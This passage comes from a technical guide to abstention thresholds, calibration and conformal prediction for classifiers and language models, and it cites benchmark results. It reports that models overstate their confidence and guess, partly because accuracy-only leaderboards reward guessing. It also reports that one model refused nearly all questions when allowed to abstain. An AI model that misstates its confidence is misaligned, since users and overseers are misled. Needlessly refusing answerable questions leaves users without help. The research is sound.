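Operators can set a distance threshold without any examples of unfamiliar inputs. For instance, they can choose the distance that 5% of familiar documents exceed, which amounts to a conformal p-value cutoff of 0.05. This fixes the share of familiar documents that the system refuses, but the share of unfamiliar documents it catches still depends on which ones it receives.

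A model's measure of familiarity can also be badly wrong. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019 that image generators trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Operators should therefore test the threshold on several kinds of unfamiliar input that they expect to encounter.

### Similarity between texts

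Systems that search text usually compare embeddings by **cosine similarity**. For two embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries and |a| is the length of a. The value is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An assistant that answers from a company's documents may abstain if no passage reaches, say, 0.8.

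A high cosine similarity mostly shows that two texts are about the same thing. "What was our revenue in 2024?" and "What was our revenue in 2025?" are almost identical but have different answers. A passage can closely match a question without containing the answer, while a useful passage in different words may score lower. The threshold therefore tests whether the system has found related text, and a language model can still give a wrong answer from it.

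The scale is also partly arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed in 2024 that, for some simple recommendation models, training doesn't determine the cosine similarities. Such a model predicts a user's interest by multiplying the matching entries of a user embedding and an item embedding and adding the products. Tripling the second entry of every item embedding and dividing the second entry of every user embedding by three changes no prediction. But it turns the item (1, 1) into (1, 3), so its cosine similarity with the item (1, 0) falls from 0.71 to 0.32. The proof covers simple linear models, not the large networks that embed text, but it shows why a cosine of 0.8 has no meaning independent of the model.

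A fixed threshold is particularly hard to set well in **semantic caching**, which saves time and money by storing earlier questions with their answers and reusing an answer when a new question is similar enough. The system abstains by sending the new question to the language model instead. If the threshold is too low, users get answers to a different question, and if it is too high, the cache saves little.

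Schroeder and colleagues (2025) found in *vCache* that a single threshold for all questions gives unpredictable error rates, because the similarity needed to safely reuse an answer differs between stored questions. An answer about resetting a password may still fit a loose paraphrase of the question, but an answer about a particular date fits only a nearly identical question. Their system lets the operator set a maximum error rate and learns a separate threshold for each stored question from whether earlier reuses would have been right. In their experiments, it stayed within that limit and reused more answers than fixed thresholds did.

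*vCache* limits joint error, which is the number of wrong reused answers divided by the number of all requests, including those that go to the language model. The share of reused answers that are wrong can be much higher.

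## Using confidence scores from language models

A cosine similarity can show that a retrieved passage is on the right topic, but it doesn't score the answer a language model writes from that passage. Operators can score the answer using the probabilities the model gives to its words, a percentage the model states, the agreement among repeated answers, the spread of meanings among those answers, or a separate predictor trained on labelled answers. Before choosing a method, they have to decide which event's probability the score should represent.

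### The event behind the score

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model gives these replies with these probabilities:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.30 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.20 |
| "Sydney" | 0.10 |

The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.40, although the model names the right city 90% of the time. A wrong answer can also have a high probability. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) gives the example of a model that returns "Sydney" with a probability of 0.70. The probability of a particular wording, the probability of an answer with a given meaning and the probability that the answer is true can therefore differ.

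Calibration also requires a rule for labeling test answers as right or wrong. Karimi and colleagues label an answer right if its cosine similarity to a reference answer reaches a threshold. A score calibrated on these labels estimates the probability that an answer resembles the reference, and a false answer on the same topic may be similar enough to be labeled right.

For long answers, operators must also choose whether to score each statement or the whole text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests treating a response with one or more falsehoods as an error. If a biography contains 20 statements, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%.

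### How each score works

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability based on the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the exact wording. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, so long answers get low scores just because they are long. Developers usually take the geometric mean instead, which is 0.9 here. The geometric mean is not the probability of any event, so it is a ranking score until someone calibrates it.

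A language model can be asked to state, as a percentage, how likely its answer is to be right. Chow's rule needs this probability, but only labelled answers can show whether the stated percentages are accurate.

An agreement score is computed by having the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness. The score is the share of the other answers that match the first, and it estimates the probability that the model would give the first answer again.

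**Semantic entropy.** This score also starts from repeated answers:

1. Group the answers by meaning. A common test is whether a second model judges that each of two answers follows from the other.
2. Find the share P(C) of the answers in each group C.
3. Calculate H = −Σ P(C) ln P(C).

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, a nine-to-one split between two meanings gives 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. Low values mean high confidence, so operators must reverse the score before applying the refusal rule. Entropy is a ranking score that describes the question as a whole, not any one answer.

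To build a **correctness predictor**, developers label a few thousand of the model's answers as right or wrong and train a small classifier to predict the label from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The classifier's output is meant to be the probability that an answer is right. In some versions, the classifier reads only the activations for the question, so two different answers to that question get the same score.

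| Score | What it estimates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Chance of this wording, or an average per token | Almost nothing, but some providers don't supply them |
| Stated percentage | Chance of being right | A few extra tokens, or a second response |
| Agreement | Chance that another answer matches | Several full responses |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings | Several full responses, plus comparisons between them |
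| Trained predictor | Chance that the answer gets the label "right" | Labelled answers and usually access to activations, then almost nothing per answer |

### Agreement as a substitute for labels

Zollo and colleagues compared most of these scores on nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and five sets of mathematics and general questions. The table shows averages over the same 36 pairings as before.

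| Score | Calibration error | AUROC | Extra responses per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.655 | 0 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.622 | 0 |
| Stated percentage | 0.268 | 0.635 | 1 |
| Agreement with 100 other answers | 0.090 | 0.836 | 100 |
| Binary agreement | 0.084 | 0.708 | 0 |
| Predictor trained on correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.732 | 0 |

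Token probabilities were worse confidence scores when they covered only the final answer and not the model's reasoning, probably because the last few tokens mostly repeat a conclusion the model has already reached. The confidence percentages the model stated did poorly even though Zollo and colleagues had picked the best of ten prompts.

Agreement among many answers ranked right answers above wrong ones far better than any other score, but few operators can pay for 100 extra responses. **Binary agreement**, the paper's method, does the extra sampling during calibration and needs no labels. The developers collect a few answers to each calibration question and record a 1 for each pair that matches and a 0 otherwise. They train a small predictor to estimate agreement from the model's activations, then recalibrate it by isotonic regression on other questions, using one pair of answers per question.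 In use, the model answers each question only once.

A single pair gives little information about its question. But if 80% of the pairs match for questions with a predicted score of 0.6, the average rate of agreement at that score is about 80%. Fitting a calibration map requires only this average at each score.

The method can guarantee calibration only for agreement, not for truth. In mathematics, agreement with 100 answers had a calibration error of 0.037, close to the 0.038 of a predictor trained on correctness labels. On the general questions, agreement had an error of 0.144, while the trained predictor's error was less than half that, at 0.064. High agreement is misleading when a model repeats the same false fact every time, which can happen.

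### Confident agreement on a wrong answer

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, studied this failure in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared semantic entropy with a correctness predictor that reads the activations for the question. These are the AUROC values on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions:

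| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither score was best for every model. With Qwen3, many questions had an entropy of almost exactly zero, and some of its answers to them were wrong. The predictor gave those questions a range of scores and often rated the wrong answers as riskier.

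Ties at zero entropy limit how low the error rate can go. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions have zero entropy and the model gets 60 of those wrong. The strictest threshold that lets the model answer any questions lets it answer all 400, with 15% error. An operator who needs 5% error can't reach it, even if the score has a high AUROC. Phillips and colleagues found this limit with Ministral on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where entropy-based scores couldn't bring error among answered cases down to 15% at any useful coverage.

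The proposed remedy is a logistic regression that combines the entropy score with the predictor's output. Across three question sets, it usually improved both the ranking and the match between the target and actual error rates. The main exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest set, where the combination didn't reliably improve that match. The tests cover short answers from small models, so the size of the problem in larger models is uncertain.

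Karimi and colleagues try to improve entropy as a confidence score without using a correctness predictor. In their Sydney example, nine of ten answers are "Sydney" and one is "Canberra". Their entropy score runs from 0 to 1 and lets an answer belong partly to both groups. Here it is 0.55, and the system abstains only above 0.58, so it would answer "Sydney". They then raise the score if the groups look unreliable, for instance if the main group is small or loosely packed. This raises the example's score to 0.62, so the system abstains. But the adjustment multiplies the odds u/(1 − u), where u is the entropy score, so a score of zero stays at zero. If all ten answers had been "Sydney", the score would have been zero and the system would still have given the wrong answer.

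Weighting the answers by quality can also improve on a plain vote. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) scores each chain of reasoning, gives better chains more weight in the vote, and uses the winning answer's share of the weighted vote as the confidence score. It sets the threshold by conformal risk control. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 82.3% with a plain majority vote, 87.4% with the weighted vote, and 90.1% when the weighted system also abstained on fewer than 5% of the problems. At least six in ten of the refused answers must therefore have been wrong, compared with about one in eight of all answers.

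### Scores from the path through the network

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds an update to a list of numbers. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) treat these updates as a path. For every layer they calculate eleven features, such as the size of the update, whether it points in the same direction as the previous one and whether it points towards the end of the path. A logistic regression predicts errors from these features and the probability of the chosen answer.

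A test of nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared a path-based confidence score with a baseline, the probability of the top option, on five sets of 10,000 multiple-choice questions. The path-based score had a lower (better) area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) in 41 of 45 pairings of a model with a question set. For Qwen2.5-72B, AURC fell from 0.073 to 0.053 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 0.256 to 0.088 on HaluSum, which is about document summaries. The gains were usually largest where the baseline was worst.

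The paper's title mentions calibrated uncertainty, but its main measure, AURC, measures only how well the scores rank answers. The training method also gives right and wrong answers equal total weight, which distorts the probabilities. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, this weighting multiplies the predicted odds of an error by about nine, so an answer with a true 10% chance of being wrong gets a predicted chance of about 50%. Operators can rank answers by this score but need a calibration map before they apply Chow's rule.

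These scores also need labelled answers for every model and task, because the signs of an error differed between tasks. In preliminary tests on a question set left out of training, the score only sometimes beat the baseline. A less transparent predictor that used all the activations did better in 21 of the 45 pairings.

### Confidence targets

All of these methods apply a threshold after the model has produced its answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the threshold in the question instead. The question then includes an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, and the same scoring scheme as *Answer or Abstain*, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

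If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering beats abstaining when its expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

The penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points at t = 0.75 and 0.9/0.1 = 9 points at t = 0.9. The table shows the expected score of answering.

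| Chance of being right | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 0.80 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.90 | +0.60 | 0 |
| 0.95 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds. The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the correct penalty of 3.

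This is Chow's rule with the model applying the threshold, so the model's estimate of p has to be calibrated. A model that estimates 0.92 when its true chance of being correct is 0.80 will answer at t = 0.9 and lose a point per question on average. The operators never see the estimate, so they can't correct it with a calibration map. They can only check the model's behaviour by counting mistakes at several values of t. At t = 0.9, for example, no more than 10% of its answers should be wrong. The 2025 paper calls meeting this standard at all thresholds "behavioral calibration".

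Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. When told the scoring rules, the models abstained more often as t rose, but not often enough. All four scored below zero at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, so each would have scored higher by never answering. Their negative scores mean that more than 25% of each model's answers were wrong at t = 0.75, and more than 10% at t = 0.9.

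The paper also tests a simple check in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. The following percentages are calculated from the paper's published scores for questions without stated rules.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Error among answered | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Error among answered, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 13% |
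| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 47% | 42% | 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 49% | 36% | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 45% | 34% | 20% | 37% |

The check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 percentage points and its right answers by 7. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank GPT-5 lower with the check than without it, and Kalai and colleagues argue that such leaderboards encourage developers to build models that guess. They concede that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so good results with a stated threshold may not carry over to everyday questions.

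### Whether incentives in the prompt work

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used a single prompt to ask for a stated confidence, announce payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and list norms such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. They tested it on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. Each cell shows coverage, then error among answered cases.

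| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97%, 53% | 100%, 44% | 96%, 68% |
| Permission to answer "I don't know" | 29%, 22% | 70%, 33% | 0.2%, 12% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56%, 32% | 71%, 33% | 45%, 57% |
| I-CALM | 56%, 36% | 71%, 32% | 45%, 52% |

Permission alone had unpredictable effects and made Llama refuse almost everything. I-CALM avoided that, but at equal coverage it did worse than a plain threshold on stated confidence for GPT-5 mini and only slightly better for Gemini. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM's abstentions targeted wrong answers 28.7% better on average than that threshold did. Most of this average comes from Llama, the oldest of the three models, which improved by 78%. Gemini improved by 16%, and GPT-5 mini got 8% worse.

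If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected payoff for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which equals the 0.4 payoff for abstaining at p = 0.7. A model that estimated p accurately and answered only above this threshold would get at most 30% of its answers wrong. All three models got more than 30% wrong.

Results with more extreme payoffs show that GPT-5 mini didn't do this calculation. In a separate comparison, 41.8% of its answers were wrong with the standard payoffs. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have restricted it to answers that were more than 99% certain, yet 42.5% of its answers were wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 should have stopped it from answering. It abstained more, and the error rate among its answers fell to 28.5%, but it still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right. Announced payoffs can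 change how often a model abstains, but an operator can't set them to match real costs and rely on the model to apply the resulting threshold.

Removing parts of the prompt also changed GPT-5 mini's behaviour. When the prompt left out the payoffs, coverage rose from 56% to 76% and error rose to 43%. Coverage fell to 25% when the prompt didn't ask the model to state its confidence, and the model withheld many more right answers.

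### Leading models in late 2026

The newest figures for leading models come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest effort setting, with a net score of 67 and 79% of questions right. On an earlier snapshot, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. The progress since then is larger than the scores suggest, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

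Fable 5.2's two figures imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong and gave no answer or a partial one to about 9%, so its error among answered cases is about 13%. With a penalty of 3 points per mistake, the same answers would score 79 − 36 = 43. With a penalty of 9, they would score 79 − 108 = −29, which is worse than never answering. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if it were told about the higher penalty, so these scores don't show how it would respond to a confidence target of 0.9.

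Models rank differently on the test's "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't right, including abstentions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%, so when they don't give the right answer, they nearly always abstain or answer only in part. Fable 5.2's figures imply a rate of more than 50%. The error among answered cases also depends on accuracy. With a 4% hallucination rate, a model that got 30% of questions right would have an error of about 9% among its answers, and one that got 70% right would have less than 2%. A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third with 8%.

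None of these measures uses a stated percentage, so they can't show whether a leading model is right 85% of the time when it claims to be 85% sure. Zong and colleagues measured this for smaller, slightly older models. With the I-CALM prompt, stated confidence on the questions the models answered differed from accuracy by about 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 31 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

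### Showing a percentage or passing on the lowest tenth

Suppose one product shows "85% sure" beside each answer that scores 0.85, while another shows no number and sends the lowest-scoring tenth of its answers to a reviewer.

A product that labels answers "85% confident" needs evidence that about 85% of those answers are right. Its developers need about 200 labelled answers with scores near 0.85 to check this to within 5 percentage points. If the product displays five levels from 55% to 95%, they need about 1,300 in total, and more if legal and medical questions have different error rates. They also have to decide whether "right" applies to the main claim or to every statement in the answer, because users will assume one or the other. If the score comes from token probabilities, agreement between sampled answers or entropy, they also need to map it to a calibrated probability before displaying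 it.

The second product needs a score that puts many of the mistakes in the lowest tenth. In the document example, the lowest tenth is band E, where 70 of 100 answers are wrong, compared with 24 in a random hundred. The product uses only the order of the scores, so they can stay uncalibrated. The developers can find the cut-off from recent scores and need labels only to check how many mistakes the reviewer would receive and how many would remain.

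Ties matter more for the second product. If a model states "95%" for 97% of its answers, only 3% score lower, and the product has to pick the rest of the reviewer's tenth at random from the tied answers. Having many answers with zero entropy doesn't cause this problem as long as they make up less than nine-tenths of all answers, because they are all at the confident end of the ranking. But the wrong answers among them still reach users, and a larger review quota helps only if another score can distinguish among the zero-entropy answers.

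## Keeping the threshold valid when cases, models or costs change

Operators test a threshold on past cases, with one version of the system and one set of costs. If any of these changes, the scores may no longer match the share of right answers (a loss of calibration), or they may separate right answers from wrong ones less well (a loss of ranking). The bound on the error rate may also stop applying, because new cases may no longer resemble the calibration set.

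A change in the mix of cases can break an error bound even when the ranking and calibration still hold. At a threshold of 0.90, the document classifier answers 400 documents in band A, with 5% error, and 200 in band B, with 15% error, so its overall error rate is 8.3%. If a new customer reverses the mix and each band stays as accurate as before, the classifier makes 10 + 60 = 70 mistakes in 600 answers, or 11.7%, which breaks a 10% limit. A calibrated score of 0.85 still corresponds to an 85% chance of being correct, so a threshold calculated from costs is still right for every document.

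| Change | Calibration | Ranking | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base rate | Lost, but often correctable | Can change between "yes" and "no" answers | Lost |
| New mix of familiar inputs | Kept if each score is equally reliable in every group | May change | Lost |
| New kinds of input | Usually lost | Often weaker | Lost |
| New model version or prompt | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested | Lost |
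| New reference database | Usually lost | May weaken | Lost |
| New costs | Kept | Kept | Kept, but the threshold may no longer be the cheapest |

### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that an invoice is fraudulent. Its operators calibrated it when 20% of invoices were fraudulent, and the share has since fallen to 5%. If π is the old base rate and π′ the new one, the correction is

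new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

For an invoice with a calibrated probability of 0.90:

1. The old odds are 0.90 / 0.10 = 9.
2. The base-rate odds have fallen from 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 to 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526, so the correction factor is 0.0526 / 0.25 = 0.21.
3. The new odds are 9 × 0.21 = 1.89, which is a probability of 1.89 / 2.89 = 0.65.

With a threshold of 0.8, the system should now abstain on this invoice. The correction raises the confidence of "no" answers. For an invoice with a 0.30 probability of fraud, the confidence in "no" rises from 70% to 92%. This "no" is now more reliable than the "yes" that had higher confidence before the correction, so operators should correct the class probabilities first and then calculate confidence from them. With more than two classes, the formula in *Shift Happens* (2021) multiplies each class's probability by its new share of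 cases divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The correction assumes that each class still looks the same and only its frequency has changed, which researchers call **label shift**. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2018) gives the example of a disease outbreak, which makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms. The assumption would fail if fraudsters started using a new invoice template. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) gives a partial test based on the chance that a random fraudulent invoice scores higher than a random honest one. Label shift doesn't change that chance, so if it has clearly changed, the correction doesn't apply. The assumption may still be false even if the test finds no clear change.

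The formula doesn't work on a score that only ranks cases. The calibrated 0.90 implies a likelihood ratio of 9 / 0.25 = 36, which stays valid when the base rate changes. If a raw score of 0.90 meant an 80% chance of fraud at the old base rate, the correct new value would be 0.46, not 0.65. Dividing every raw score by ten would keep the same ranking, but the formula would turn 0.09 into 0.02. Operators with only a ranking score can instead reweight their old labelled cases, counting each fraudulent invoice as 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25 of a case and each honest one as 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19, and choose a new threshold from the weighted error rates.

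They also need to know the new base rate. If the classifier flags 90% of fraudulent invoices and 5% of honest ones, and it now flags 9.25% of all invoices, the base rate is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 5%. A method by Saerens and colleagues estimates the base rate from the probabilities instead. It corrects them with a guessed base rate, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) point out that this method assumes calibrated probabilities, and they found it hard to beat after suitable calibration (*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*).

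### What happens to thresholds on unfamiliar inputs

A modest change in the mix of cases can push the error rate above its limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for three small language models on school science questions, with a 10% limit on error among answered cases. Easy, medium and hard questions each made up a third of the calibration set, but in the test set half were hard and 17% were easy.

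| Model | Limit exceeded, same mix | Limit exceeded, harder mix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% of 500 resamples | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 15% |

The rates for the same mix are above the intended 5%, probably in part because the procedure tries 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried. Salem and colleagues first defined difficulty by the same score that the threshold uses, which exaggerated the effect for Qwen. When they used another model's score to define difficulty, the three rates were 31%, 36% and 39%. Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level lowered them to between 2% and 7%. Another comparison suggests that much of the benefit of group thresholds comes from answering less often, since a single threshold with the same coverage protected the groups about as well.

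In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested larger changes, including new subjects, longer lists of options and reworded options. Two Qwen3 models picked answers from a list. They set the threshold with *Learn then Test*, for a 10% limit with 90% confidence. Nine test sets and three training runs gave 27 tests per model.

| Rule | Small model: limit exceeded | Coverage | Larger model: limit exceeded | Coverage |
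|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the top probability | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Threshold on a learned risk score | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Answer only if the conformal set has one option | 14 of 27 | 54% | 9 of 27 | 74% |

The learned score also uses the number of options and the gap between the top two. Within each test set, it ranked answers hardly better than the top probability did, so its advantage probably comes from putting questions with few and many options on a common scale. On two sets with many options, 30% to 60% of the small model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong, so no threshold could have helped it much.

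Inputs with no right answer on the list are even harder. Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option, so every remaining answer was wrong, but with the learned score the small model abstained on only 36% of questions and the larger one on 17%.

A ranking measure such as AUROC can fail to show that a threshold no longer meets its limit. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied a system that detects cars with laser sensors and rejects uncertain detections. They chose a threshold in clear weather for a 10% error limit and used it unchanged in rain. AUROC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, but the average share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 9% to 17%. The detector made more mistakes in rain, so the system accepted more of them even though the score separated correct from wrong detections just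 as well. The clear and rainy recordings also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

In other cases the ranking gets worse. Rabanser and Papernot found that as image corruption became more severe, a classifier's accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below what a perfect ordering would achieve.

### New models, prompts and databases

A software update can change what a given score means. Patel and Jung took a threshold from one detector and dataset and applied it to a separately trained detector on another dataset. AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.905, but the threshold accepted about 25% of wrong detections instead of 8% because the scores had shifted. Operators should therefore choose a new threshold for each version, even when the new version is more accurate.

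A prompt can have the same effect. Salem and colleagues reused Qwen3-4B's threshold after changing the prompt:

| Prompt | Error with old threshold | Coverage | Error with new threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.3% | 87% | 7.3% | 87% |
| Formal wording | 7.8% | 90% | 7.8% | 90% |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 67% | 6.7% | 36% |

Coverage fell with the reasoning prompt even under the old threshold, so an operator who watched only for a rise in coverage would have missed the problem. Salem and colleagues also compressed the models to lower numerical precision, and error stayed below 10%. But they chose a new threshold at each precision, so this doesn't show that an old threshold would remain valid after compression.

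A new reference database changes what the system compares each case with. A longer face watchlist produces more false alerts, and a larger document collection is more likely to contain a misleadingly similar passage.

### Weighted conformal prediction

If operators know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. In Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, the weight of an input x is

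w(x) = how common x is now / how common x was in the calibration data.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 calibration documents are scans, but scans now make up 60% of new documents. Each scan gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 and each typed document 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. The operators use these weights to calculate the conformal p-values, and the new document also gets its own weight.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this with prediction intervals for aircraft-wing noise, aiming for 90% set coverage. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% with one. Using the true weights brought it back to 90.8%, but results varied more from split to split, because weighting reduces the effective sample size to about

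(Σ w)² / Σ w².

For the 1,000 documents this is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500.

The guarantee holds only if the right answer depends on the input in the same way as before. Operators also have to know the weights. If they estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs, the guarantee is no longer exact. New inputs must also lie within the range of the calibration data, because weighting cannot make up for a type of document that the data lacks. *KMM-CP* (2026) sets out this condition.

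The guarantee applies to prediction sets, not to the error rate among answered cases, and it holds only on average over calibration sets, as in ordinary conformal prediction. Operators who want a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence, rather than only on average, can use a weighted form of Learn then Test, one of the methods compared in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026).

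### Adaptive conformal prediction

Gibbs and Candès took another approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method needs no model of the change and adjusts the p-value cutoff after every case:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, α_t the current cutoff, γ the step size, and err_t is 1 if the last set missed the right label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the cutoff from 0.100 to 0.091, which makes later sets larger. A hit raises it to 0.101, so nine hits cancel one miss.

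The long-run miss rate approaches the target however the data change, because the cutoff can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. After T cases, the gap is at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ). With a starting cutoff α₁ of 0.10, a step size γ of 0.01 and 10,000 cases, this limit is about 0.9 percentage points. The long-run average can still be on target when a week with too many misses is followed by an overcautious one. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains that a small step adapts slowly, while a large one may make set coverage unstable.

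The method needs the true outcome of every case, including those on which the system abstained. It therefore suits forecasts of the next day's electricity demand, which can be checked a day later, but not a document classifier whose operators rarely learn the correct document type.

### Monitoring without labels

Operators can continuously track coverage, the distribution of scores and the share of each predicted label, because none of these requires knowing the correct labels. Suppose the document system has 40% coverage at a threshold of 0.97, which met the 10% limit with 95% confidence. If it receives 1,000 documents a week, the difference between a week's coverage and the tested figure has a standard error of 2.2 points. Weekly coverage below about 33% or above 47% would rarely occur by chance.

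Tracking coverage and scores isn't enough, however. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of 200 familiar cases followed by 200 shifted ones. A detector based on distance from familiar inputs detected new subjects in 97% to 98% of streams, usually within about a dozen cases. When only the class frequencies changed, detectors based on confidence or distance caught the change in at most 1% of streams, because each input still resembled familiar ones. A test that compared the share of each predicted label in a window of 50 cases with its usual share detected 95% of these changes with the small model and 99% with the larger one, with false alarm rates of 6% and 10% respectively.

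Raising the threshold after an alarm helps, but not reliably. On a set of knowledge questions, 84% of the larger model's streams exceeded the 10% limit under a system that raised its threshold after an alarm, compared with 100% under a system that kept one threshold. The two systems also used different scores, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. No unlabelled signal can detect a change in the right answers themselves, such as when a company starts filing receipts as invoices.

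### Bias from missing outcomes

Operators often learn outcomes for only some cases, and those cases aren't typical. With the threshold at 0.97, the document classifier answers 400 of 1,000 documents:

| Outcomes the operators know | Right / known | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 760 / 1,000 | 76% |
| Answered documents only | 380 / 400 | 95% |
| Abstained documents only, from the clerks | 380 / 600 | 63% |

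Operators can't tell from the outcomes for answered documents whether a lower threshold would be safe, which matters if abstention becomes more expensive. Nor can they use outcomes from the clerks to find the mistakes that reach users. Complaints reveal only some of those mistakes. If users report 40% of wrong answers, the operators hear of 8 of the 20 mistakes and see an error rate of 2% instead of 5%.

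Bias can also arise within a score band. If the clerks record the right type only for blurred scans, the operators will find 73% accuracy in band B, although the whole band's accuracy is 85%. A calibration map fitted to those records would give probabilities that are too low for the band.

A random sample avoids these problems if it includes both answered and abstained cases. When the system abstains, it should store the answer it would have given, and the auditors should label each document without seeing that answer.

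### Sizing an audit

Suppose 6,000 documents arrive in a month, and the classifier answers 2,400. The operators audit 300 random answered documents and 100 random abstained ones, and find that the classifier's prediction was right for 285 of the answered documents and 63 of the abstained ones. Each audited answer represents 8 documents and each audited abstention 36, so estimated overall accuracy is (285 × 8 + 63 × 36) / 6,000 = 76%. Pooling the 400 documents without these weights would give 87%.

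The 300 answered documents test the 10% limit. Patel and Jung use three verdicts for such a test: the data show that the limit holds, show that it doesn't, or leave the question open. With exact binomial tests at 95% confidence, the operators can fix these rules before the audit:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 to 21 mistakes in 300 | Keep the threshold |
| 22 to 39 mistakes | Raise the threshold and audit a new sample, with its size fixed in advance |
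| 40 or more mistakes | Stop automatic answers and revalidate |
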